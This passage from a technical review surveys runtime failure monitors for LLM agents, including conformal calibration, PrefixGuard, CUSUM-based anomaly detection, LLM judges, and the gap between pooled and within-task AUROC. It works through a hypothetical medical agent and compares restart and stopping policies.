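Saeed and colleagues write that no such guarantee is possible for changes the system has not seen, so they measured how often its error rate exceeded the 10% target. They tested two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on nine kinds of changed data with three training runs each. The table shows how many of the 27 tests exceeded the target.

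| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 5 | 3 |
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 15 | 5 |
| Conformal sets, answering only if one option remains | 14 | 9 |

The learned score kept most tests within the target, but the models answered only 38% and 56% of the questions. The choice of score matters, since the first two methods used the same certification procedure. The guarantee for conformal sets does not limit errors among answered questions, so their poor results do not contradict it.

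In a separate test, the team removed the correct option, so every answer was wrong. With the learned score and a 10% target, the smaller model still answered 64% of these questions and the larger one 83%.

A stricter target can make the system decline nearly every question. With a 5% error target, the full version of SHIFT-JEV, which certified its thresholds on familiar data, declined every changed question with the smaller model and answered only 1.4% with the larger one. Certifying a 5% error rate at 90% confidence takes at least 45 answered calibration questions, even if the model makes no errors. With the 60 to 350 answered questions available, the model's observed error rate had to be below about 2% to 3% to meet the target.

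### What a guaranteed rate means in use

Suppose the medical agent fails on 2% of queries, and its monitor catches 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%. Out of 10,000 queries, 200 are failures, and the monitor flags 160 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 successful answers. Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged answers, or 14%, are failures, so pharmacists reviewing them read about six good answers for each bad one.

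The same recall and false-alarm rate lead to very different workloads if the agent's failure rate changes:

| Agent's failure rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Failures among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 16 | 998 | 1.6% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% | 0.45% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% | 5.3% |

At a 2% failure rate, the monitor is still useful if the hospital can staff the checks. Pharmacists read 11% of the answers and find 80% of the failures, and the failure rate among the remaining answers falls from 2% to 0.45%. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.6% for half the flags to be correct at the same recall. The hospital could use conformal calibration to meet that target, but this would mean raising the threshold, and the monitor would probably catch fewer failures.

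The last column also shows why a guarantee about unflagged answers is more fragile than one about false alarms. The false-alarm rate depends only on successful runs, so it can stay at 10% even if failures become more common. But if the agent began failing on 20% of queries, a hospital that had certified an error rate below 1% among unflagged answers would see that rate rise to 5.3%, even if the monitor worked as before.

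## Warnings while a multi-step run is under way

A flag on the final result comes too late if the agent changes files, places orders or sends messages during the run. A monitor for such an agent has to score the run after every step, using only the part of the trajectory recorded so far, called the prefix.

Small risks add up over a long run. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task, a 50-step run has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. False alarms add up too. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each step will interrupt about 40% of successful 50-step runs.

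### How early runs go wrong

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Faults usually entered early, and in most runs the trajectory already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure if an agent had used it. The systems detected a problem in a third of the runs, but their response never undid the damage.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured when failed runs lost their chance of success. They took 47 failed runs of a programming agent, restarted the agent many times from intermediate steps and counted how often it succeeded. This gives the prefix value V(hₜ), the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from its first t steps. In a failed run, the value starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero.

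The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code, while the agent was still exploring. The run was almost certainly lost a median of six steps later. In 30 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. A monitor that relies on error messages will therefore often be too late, and one designed to detect a single fatal mistake may not find one. Measuring the values took about 331 restarts per run, so the method can help researchers grade monitors but requires far too much computation to serve as one.

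Early warnings can also save money. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026), failed runs that triggered a warning used, on average, 47% to 64% of their tokens after the warning, depending on the level of the task.

### How PrefixGuard scores a run

PrefixGuard, the monitor by Huang and colleagues, is trained on completed runs labeled only as successes or failures. It first converts every step into a record with fixed fields, such as the action, the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. A language model locates these fields in the raw logs, using 12 sample steps per benchmark. It does this once, before training, so scoring a new run requires no language model calls.

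A small neural network then assigns each step to one of 16 event types, or 32 for the largest benchmark. The network learns groupings that help predict failure instead of using predefined types, so one type can cover several tools.

A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the earlier steps forward, turns the events into a risk score:

hₜ = GRU(aₜ, hₜ₋₁)

rₜ = σ(w·hₜ + b)

Here aₜ contains the probabilities of the event types at step t, and hₜ is the summary of the run so far. GRU (gated recurrent unit) is the type of recurrent network used, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Because the score depends on the summary, the same event can raise it in one run and not in another.

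The score estimates the probability that the run will fail within H more steps. If H is 3 and a training run fails at step 20, the prefixes ending at steps 17 to 20 are positive examples and all earlier ones are negative, even if the agent made its fatal mistake at step 5. If H is infinite, every prefix of a failed run is positive.

### What PrefixGuard caught, and how early

Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks, whose tasks include using websites, serving customers and working at a command line. They set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. Averaged over the values of H, recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench.

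Recall counts any alarm before the last step, so it doesn't show whether anyone had time to act. The study also measured lead, the share of the run remaining at the first alarm. The figures below are averages over all failed runs, counting lead as zero for runs the monitor missed.

| Benchmark | Recall, H = 3 | Lead, H = 3 | Recall, H = ∞ | Lead, H = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
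| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

The long horizon gave much earlier warnings but caught somewhat fewer failures on three of the four benchmarks. On WebArena with H = 3, when PrefixGuard caught a failing run, only about 7% of the run was left at the first alarm.

Recall alone can mislead because it doesn't measure how early an alarm comes. A simpler detector, which flags unusual counts of actions, caught every failed run on three benchmarks at the same target false-alarm rate, but its alarms came with only 4% to 8% of the run left. On TerminalBench, where runs average 37 steps, that is one or two steps.

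Another way to balance accuracy against early warning is to learn when to raise the alarm. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) trains a risk score on labels for whole runs and adds a separate stopping rule, with a setting that lets the user favour earlier or more accurate alarms.

PrefixGuard's accuracy does not depend on its event types. When Huang and colleagues fed the step records directly to the recurrent network, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. PrefixGuard's advantage over older methods seems to come from using full records of each step and training on outcomes.

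The team also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without training it for the task, to estimate the chance of failure within three steps. On the same measure, it scored 0.45 on WebArena, 0.40 on τ²-Bench, 0.08 on SkillsBench and 0.11 on TerminalBench, while PrefixGuard scored between 0.56 and 0.84. Random guessing would have scored about 0.09 on SkillsBench, so the model did no better than chance there.

This comparison favours PrefixGuard. The judge had to predict when a run would end as well as whether it would fail, and it had no access to other runs of the same tasks. PrefixGuard was trained on thousands of runs, including some of every task in the test, so its score may partly come from having learned which tasks are hard. The judge's test was also small, with 200 prefixes per benchmark. On three of the four benchmarks, only about 14 to 17 of those prefixes would be positive.

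### Explaining an alarm

An operator cannot tell from a risk score what to look at, so PrefixGuard also builds a finite automaton. This is a diagram with a fixed set of states in which each event leads from one state to the next. PrefixGuard starts with a tree of all the event sequences in the training data, then merges branches that have similar failure rates and whose rates stay similar after the same next event. The resulting automata averaged between 5 and 32 states, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and kept about 91% of the recurrent network's score.

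In one τ²-Bench task, an agent had to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. Two runs followed the same path at first. In the successful run, the agent then switched the phone to a 4G/5G network, while in the other it kept repeating repairs and left the phone on 2G. The failed run reached a high-risk state at step 13, seven steps before it ended. An operator could compare the two paths to see what the agent had left undone.

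The automaton can also help check explicit rules. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for retail tasks, such as one that permits an action only if the order's status allows it. They found violations in 19 of 94 failed runs and in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had marked as successful. A monitor trained only on the benchmark's labels would learn to treat those 21 runs as successful.

### Learning only from healthy runs

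PrefixGuard trained on at least 4,000 runs per benchmark, including many failures, but a hospital with a new agent may have almost no recorded failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents a monitor that needs only healthy runs and flags departures from them.

At each step, the monitor measures the meaning of the output, the uncertainty of its tokens, and details of the action, such as the tool and any error. A recurrent network with fixed random connections predicts the next step's measurements. Only its final layer needs fitting, which takes 1.7 seconds. The monitor then compares the prediction error with its usual size in healthy runs to compute a surprise score, z.

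A fault can make every step slightly surprising without making any one step alarming. The monitor therefore uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a technique that E. S. Page published in 1954:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

The allowance κ is how much surprise a step can have without raising the sum. In a healthy run, z averages about zero, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Suppose κ is 0.5, the alarm sounds when S exceeds 3, and every step after a fault has a z of 1. The sum then grows by 0.5 per step, reaching 3 at step 6 and setting off the alarm at step 7. A single step with a z of 3 would raise the sum from zero to only 2.5.

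The drawback is that the alarm can come late. If z were 0.6 after the fault, the alarm would take 31 steps, and if z were 0.5 or less, it would never sound. Dubey keeps a separate sum for each kind of signal and uses the highest, because averaging could hide a fault that affects only one kind of signal.

### Which failures stand out

Dubey tested the monitor on small Qwen and Llama models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly by injecting faults into runs. Across nine sets of runs, detection varied greatly by fault type, though not every set contained every type.

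| Injected fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| An abrupt change of goal | 66–86% on four of five sets |
| A garbled tool result | 5–50% |
| The wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor detects changes in behaviour well but often misses bad content. If the medical agent opens the wrong guideline and then works through it normally, its behaviour looks healthy. Adding measurements of content, such as whether a search result matched the query, raised detection of content faults from 27% to 58%. The monitor still missed slow changes of goal, because each step was close to the expected behaviour.

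Failures that arose naturally were harder to catch. Of 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed. In three of these the agent invented a figure, and the monitor caught only one. Seven others stopped without giving an answer. A five-line program that looks for an empty final step or an unfinished tool call caught all seven, with no false alarms.

The monitor also needs time to accumulate evidence. In AFTraj-2K, a public set of runs, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. On this set, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

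### Moving a monitor to another agent

Dubey's monitor learns what is normal for one agent, and a different model may behave differently. Dubey calibrated it on runs by Qwen2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885. The Llama failures were therefore detectable, but the baseline learned from Qwen did not fit Llama.

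Even a new temperature setting can cause false alarms. In the 30 runs without injected faults, the agent ran at temperature 0.9, and the monitor still flagged 36% of healthy runs after recalibration at that temperature.

If the hospital's vendor replaced the underlying model, the hospital would need to collect new runs and confirm that they are healthy before it could trust the alarms again. It would also need to see the agent's tool calls and results. Token probabilities matter much less, since removing them left the AUROC unchanged on the four sets of runs Dubey tested.

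Monitors that learn from failures may transfer better, but there is little evidence for this. Huang and colleagues did not test PrefixGuard on new tasks or new agents.

### Recomputing the answer

Some errors can be caught without a statistical monitor. Dubey wrote a program that recomputes the total in an agent's answer from the results its tools returned. If the medical agent finds a dose of 6 mg per kilogram and a weight of 20 kg but answers 160 mg, a similar program would calculate 120 mg and flag the answer. A second check tests whether the agent made every tool call the task required.

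On the same runs, the totals check caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 successful runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63 successful runs (17%). Adding the check for required calls raised the programs' catch rate to 96%. By the 3/m rule, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5% after 63 runs without a false alarm.

Dubey wrote the checks after studying failures in these runs, so the result could have been too favourable. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks together caught 93% of failures, and the totals check alone caught 54%. Neither raised a false alarm on 64 successful runs. The checks also worked on Llama without adjustment, because arithmetic doesn't depend on how an agent behaves.

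A total can be checked only after the agent states it, which may be at the end of the run. A third check works earlier, testing whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with corrupted content. It flagged 218 runs in all, 215 of them within one step of the fault.

These checks suit tasks where the calculation, the tool formats or the list of required calls is known. A programmer would have to write new checks for each kind of task, and many tasks, such as summarising a patient's history, have no total to recompute.

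The checks also don't verify the numbers they receive. If the drug reference wrongly gives 12 mg per kilogram, the agent and the program will both calculate 240 mg. Catching a plausible but false value still requires an outside source.

### Rolling back a failed run

A warning is more useful if it leads to a correction. Dubey took 55 runs that had produced a wrong answer, returned each to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue. One group continued without any hint, to account for runs that succeed on a second attempt by luck.

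| Message to the agent after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Use the calculator | 28% |
| Check the work again | 36% |
| Which check failed, with details and values | 36% |
| Which check failed, without values | 45% |

Only the message naming the failed check did significantly better than no message after correction for testing several messages. Detailed messages, which supplied values, did not help more, even though 26 of the 55 contained the correct total. Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. The checks did not flag any correct runs, so the message did not turn any of them into failures.

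In a separate test with five kinds of injected fault, retrying fixed only changes of goal, and did so in four of five runs. A broken tool returns the same bad result on a retry, so the best response is to stop the run and call a person. Rollback also assumes that the agent's actions can be undone, which is true of a calculation but not of a submitted police tip.

Shen and colleagues found that restarting a run from scratch can improve the success rate even without a hint. They restarted runs at points where the measured chance of success had fallen well below that of a fresh start. The 240 fresh runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if the original runs had continued. In practice, a controller would need a substitute for those measurements that takes less computation.

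### A model that judges every step

After each step, a language model can read the entire run so far and decide whether to stop it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this. It classifies the run as safe so far or as containing a decisive error. If it finds an error, it identifies the step, the agent responsible and the reason. They compared it with general models on 163 failed and 169 successful runs from their own dataset, AFTraj-2K.

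| Judge | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Seconds per call | Price per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 77% | 2% | 1.0 | runs on own hardware |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87% | 43% | 25.8 | $2.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 68% | 12.1 | $0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 86% | 3.6 | $3.69 |

The general models caught more failures but stopped so many good runs that few users would keep them on. On failed runs, 30% of DeepSeek's alarms and about half of GPT-4.1's and Gemini's also came before the error, compared with 2% of AgentForesight's.

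The delay is a bigger problem than the cost. Runs in the dataset averaged 11.5 turns, so judging one with DeepSeek would cost about three cents but add five minutes if the agent waited for each verdict. Dubey's monitor takes less than a millisecond per step. The judge's costs also grow faster than the length of the run, because each call includes all the earlier steps.

AgentForesight's low false-alarm rate may not hold in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained a tool error or a turn that strayed from its goal, so the test included few of the mistakes that agents make and then correct. Three of the four false alarms came on mathematics runs in which the agent had corrected itself. The model also located errors better than the general judges did on another set of runs, Who&When. But that set contains only failures, so this test doesn't measure how often the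 model would raise false alarms in a new deployment.

The team also rolled failed runs back to the step each judge had named. AgentForesight's alarms led to success in 66% of cases, DeepSeek's in 60% and GPT-4.1's in 44%. The test had no comparison group that continued from the same points without a diagnosis, so it is unclear how much the diagnosis helped. More than half of the failures in the full dataset came from inserting an error into a successful run, and removing that error should make success likely. The test also left out good runs, which a judge with many false alarms would interrupt.

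Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, judge completed runs. They then estimated the effect of restarting at the first mistake a judge reported, and they included successful runs in the estimate. Restarting at the judges' steps lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, while restarting at the measured points raised it from 44% to 57%. The two newest judges reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. At about two-thirds of the steps the judges named, the agent's measured chance of success had not fallen.

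How well a judge does depends on the kind of failure. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Discern*, tested general models on AFTraj-2K and on StepShield, a set of runs for monitoring safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.71 on AFTraj-2K and 0.96 on StepShield, while GPT-5.4 had 0.51 and 0.88. The models seem much better at recognising unsafe conduct than at predicting whether a task will fail. The team's own monitor, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on run outcomes, scored 0.96 and 0.94.

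Judges and statistical monitors can also miss different failures. Dubey compared the statistical monitor with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on the same runs. The judge caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the runs with corrupted content, while the monitor caught all of those runs. Overall, the judge detected 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy cases.

This suggests running the lightweight monitor on every step and calling the judge only when the monitor flags one. In Dubey's simulation, this took 6% of the calls needed to judge every step but kept only 43% of the detections. It kept 82% under Dubey's initial assumption that the judge caught 90% of failures.

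## Whether a warning concerns the task or the run

A high risk score during a run can mean that the agent usually fails the task, or that this run is going worse than the agent's other attempts at the same task. Restarting can help in the second case but probably not in the first.

### Two ways to compute the same score

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. A monitor that scored each run only by how often the agent fails that task would give 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second.

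Ten of the 20 runs failed and ten succeeded, so there are 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the failure has the higher score. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have the same score, and each of these ties counts as half. In the last pair, the success has the higher score. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.900. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.500.

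The first figure is the pooled AUROC, which compares failures and successes from all tasks together. The within-task AUROC compares only runs by the same model on the same task. If w is the share of pairs that come from the same model and task, then:

AUROC(pooled) = w × AUROC(within) + (1 − w) × AUROC(across)

In the Django example, w is 18%, but it shrinks as a benchmark grows. If an agent attempts 500 tasks ten times each, a failed run can be compared with at most nine successes on the same task and perhaps thousands on other tasks. In one set of runs of this size, w was 0.068%. Going from guessing to perfect on same-task pairs would raise a monitor's pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003. With one run per task, w is zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that a pooled score from such a benchmark cannot by itself show that a monitor learned anything from the attempt.

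### What a score can reach without watching the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues needed many attempts at the same tasks, so they used three public collections of agent runs.

| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 Llama 3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 83% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 52% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 58% |

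The first two sets of runs contain programming tasks, and the third covers ten kinds of work. Two more sets, added to study hidden states, contain runs in which open-weight models attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times each. Across all five sets, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC consisted of runs from different combinations of model and task.

A "difficulty oracle" scores a run by how often the same model failed its other attempts at the task. On the SWE-agent runs, its pooled AUROC was 0.945, but its AUROC within tasks was exactly 0.500 because it gives every attempt at a task the same score. The published monitors that the study discusses have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, so the monitors' results alone do not show that they detect failing runs.

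The oracle needs earlier attempts at the same task, so it can't be used on a new one. A predictor that used only the task's text and the name of the software project reached 0.598 on the same runs. Difficulty can be easier to predict when tasks are already labelled. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's own labels for difficulty and subject gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also measured how much observing a run improves failure prediction when the task's history is already known. On LiveClawBench, the failure rate of other attempts at the same task predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.726 for a predictor based on the whole current run. Combining the two gave 0.923, so the current run added only 0.029.

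### Published monitors under the stricter test

The study tested three monitors by other researchers. The first comes from *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026). It turns past runs into a diagram of which action follows which, then uses a run's path through the diagram to predict failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt this monitor from the published description and got a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the original 0.799.

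The second, *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), makes benchmarks cheaper by ending a run once its outcome seems clear. The third, Dubey's monitor, learns from healthy runs.

| Monitor | Stage of the run | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automata, on SWE-agent | After one turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval, on SWE-rebench | Before the agent acts | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
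| EarlyEval, on SWE-rebench | End of the run | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |
| Dubey's monitor, on SWE-rebench | After more than 30 steps | 0.58–0.60 | 0.55–0.57 |

EarlyEval reached most of its pooled score before the run began. This is less of a problem for its own purpose, estimating an agent's total score on a benchmark, and Shi and colleagues report that it removes 13% to 26% of steps and predicts outcomes with 89% to 97% accuracy. Knowing which tasks are hard is useful for estimating a total score, but not for deciding whether to interrupt a particular run.

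The study did not test PrefixGuard, whose score may also come partly from knowing which tasks are hard.

The choice of checkpoint can also make a monitor look better. Cho and colleagues measured early prediction at points like 25% of the way through a run, but nobody knows when a run is a quarter done until it ends. The rebuilt monitor had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% point and 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had about as much of the run to read. The run's final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614, so much of the apparent gain came from information that a live monitor would not have.

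### Whether hidden states reveal more

In this study, classifiers that read the models' internals performed close to chance within a task. They were trained on hidden states from the first ten turns and had average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513 on the two open-weight models. For one of these models, the data were sufficient to rule out values above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

Bulut found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. A classifier that read a model's hidden states after only four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On 22 problems with enough successes and failures among 256 attempts each, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. A second classifier, trained to ignore differences between problems, reached at most 0.556. Most of the within-problem signal came from three problems on which failure was rare. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter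 than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that hidden states gave an early signal strong enough to make stopping runs worthwhile, and that monitors based on behaviour alone were consistently weaker. Its experiments used a text-based crafting game and a simulated shop, where early mistakes may be easier to detect than in programming. Even if the result holds more widely, a customer with black-box access could not use the hidden-state signal.

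### Signals that come late

Run-level signals get stronger as a run continues. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' own predictor rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The rise did not come from short runs dropping out, because the same runs were compared at both points.

Weaker agents also fail more visibly. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the correlation between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The figures for single models are rough, since all 17 together supplied only about 1,000 same-task pairs. But the SWE-rebench runs fit the pattern, since they came from a strong model and the predictor stayed at chance on them through 20 turns.

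A model's stated confidence also becomes useful late in a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models use web search to answer each of a set of difficult research questions eight times, giving their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, neither confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities averaged above 0.60.

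For one model, GLM-4.7, they also had a second model read each unfinished run and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. These are the results on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online:

| Share of the run completed | Stated confidence | External monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.622 |
| 50% | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| 90% | 0.701 | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.933 | 0.806 |

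The external monitor was a better guide than the agent's own confidence until the agent finished, when the agent's confidence became the better guide. Li and colleagues attribute this late improvement to the way agents search. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. If an agent is about to drop a line of search, its low confidence in that line is little indication of how the run will end.

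The wording of the question doesn't seem to explain why confidence was weak early and strong at the end. In the main experiment, the models stated how likely the current step was to find something relevant. In two other versions, the question was about the final answer, and the pattern was the same.

These AUROCs are pooled, so question difficulty could account for part of them. To check, the team divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into three groups by how many of the eight attempts succeeded. In each group, confidence had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last change of direction and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it. Each group still mixes questions of somewhat different difficulty, but a rise this large suggests that late confidence reflects the run.

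The external monitor's 0.680 at the halfway point is harder to interpret. More difficult questions probably produce more failed searches, and the first half of a long run can include more of them. The paper did not repeat the comparison by difficulty for this monitor.

Early signals were stronger on TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line. Halfway through a run, the stated confidence of three models had AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78. Early trouble may be more likely to last there because a bad command, unlike a bad search, can leave a file damaged. These AUROCs are also pooled across tasks, of which there were 89.

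### Training on pairs from the same task

A developer can try to build a monitor that responds to the run instead of the task. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 11 attempts at each of 350 programming tasks. It reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. Part of its training used pairs of runs on the same task, one successful and one failed, cut off at about the same stage. For each pair, the training reduced this quantity:

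−ln σ(s₊ − s₋)

Here s₊ and s₋ are the monitor's scores for the successful and the failed run, and σ converts their difference to a number between 0 and 1. Both runs share the same task, so knowing that the task is hard does not help tell them apart. The monitor also learned from the outcomes of individual runs, where knowing the task's difficulty does help. In use, it raises no alarm in the first 20 steps.

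Wang and colleagues set the monitor's threshold so that it would stop about 5% of successful runs. On four agents, including one built on the closed model Gemini 3 Flash, the monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 10.0% to 12.0%.

The largest saving came on Qwen3.6-27B. Out of 500 test runs, the monitor stopped 51 that would have failed and 16 that would have succeeded. The agent solved 317 tasks instead of 333, but used about 16% fewer tokens per solved task. This is better evidence for stopping runs than the early monitors provided, perhaps because this monitor waits 20 steps.

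It is less clear how much of the result comes from the run. When Wang and colleagues removed the recent steps from the monitor's input, leaving the task description and the monitor's step count, it still caught 22.8% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures, compared with 30.5% with the full input. On a smaller Qwen model, it caught 39.0% without the recent steps and 39.8% with them.

The restart experiment checks this more directly. If an alarm means that a run has gone wrong, a fresh attempt at the same task should succeed more often than the stopped run would have. With a looser threshold, the monitor stopped 194 of Qwen3.6-27B's 500 runs. About 80 of these would have succeeded if allowed to continue, and about 81 of the fresh attempts succeeded, so the stopped runs were hardly worse than the agent's usual attempts at those tasks. Across three agents and two thresholds, the paper's figures imply that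 fresh attempts succeeded between 0.5 and 8 percentage points more often than the stopped runs would have. The alarms gave some information about the run, but apparently much more about the task.

Restarting worked better when the new run could use the old one's work. Wang and colleagues saved the stopped agent's code changes and offered them to the new run as an optional patch. With the looser threshold, restarting with this patch available raised the share of tasks Qwen3.6-27B solved from 66.6% to 71.8% and used 43.8% more tokens. Restarting without it raised the share to only 66.8% and used 18.2% more tokens.

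### How good a monitor must be to stop runs

Stopping a run to save tokens helps only if the agent can use them better elsewhere. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting the tasks solved. One policy gave every task a turn. Another chose tasks by their expected success per token, using success rates from a different model's attempts. With 2 million tokens, the first policy solved 53 of 500 tasks and the second solved 162. A policy that used the agent's true success rates solved 173.

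They then added a monitor that could stop runs after five turns. With stopping alone, agents solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than with task choice alone. With both, agents solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer than with task choice alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The team simulated monitors of known quality to find out how good the monitor would have to be. Stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had measured scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens. This is likely because a tight budget already goes to tasks the agent usually solves, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

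These thresholds depend on the benchmark and the budget, and reflect only the number of tasks solved. If a failed run could send a false tip to the police, an operator might accept a much weaker monitor, because missing a failure would be far worse than wasting a good run.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that correcting an agent in the middle of a run can derail reasoning that was going well. Even with perfect prediction of failures, such corrections raised the success rate by at most 4 to 8 percentage points. Li and colleagues also found that restarting after a low-confidence final answer gave higher accuracy than making the agent reconsider midway, for a similar number of steps. Waiting for the final answer suits web searches, but not tasks where the agent takes actions it cannot undo.

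### Which decisions each warning supports

| Decision | What the warning must concern |
|---|---|
| Decline a question, or send it to a person before the agent starts | The task |
| Use a stronger model or allow more attempts | The task |
| Divide a limited budget among tasks | The task |
| Choose which finished answers a person should check | Either |
| Stop a run and start again from scratch | The run |
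| Choose between several runs on the same task | The run |

Pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure for the first four decisions. A hospital that can check 50 of the day's 1,000 answers wants the 50 most likely to be wrong, whether the question was hard or the run went badly. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend using monitors to rank runs for review. They also show why a monitor should first have to beat a simple baseline. On customer-service tasks, the number of steps in a run had an AUROC of 0.716, while a monitor that compared the run's text with the text of successful runs had 0.551.

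A failure map gives task-level warnings. HalMit's comparison with stored failures gives the same result each time a nurse asks the same question, so its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5. Semantic entropy has nearly the same limitation because it gives every answer to a question the same score, whereas SelfCheckGPT can at least rank the answers.

Suppose the map shows that the medical agent gets 30% of children's antifungal doses wrong. If nurses ask one such question ten times and three of the answers are wrong, the map flags all ten. Sending them all to a pharmacist catches the three errors but adds seven unnecessary checks. Rerunning the agent on flagged questions would not help, because the new answer would also have a 30% chance of being wrong.

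For many tasks, knowing the task is largely enough to predict whether a run will fail. In the five sets of runs, the same model both succeeded and failed on only 22% to 41% of its tasks. On the rest, every recorded attempt ended the same way, although some tasks had only a few attempts.

Task-level knowledge can carry over from one agent to another. The two open-weight models' success rates on the 500 shared tasks had a correlation of 0.86, which is why one model's record was a good guide to allocating the other's budget. But on SWE-rebench, starting with success rates from the SWE-agent runs led to 46 solved tasks, compared with 53 when starting with no information. A hospital that reuses a map from another agent should therefore test it on some of its own questions first.

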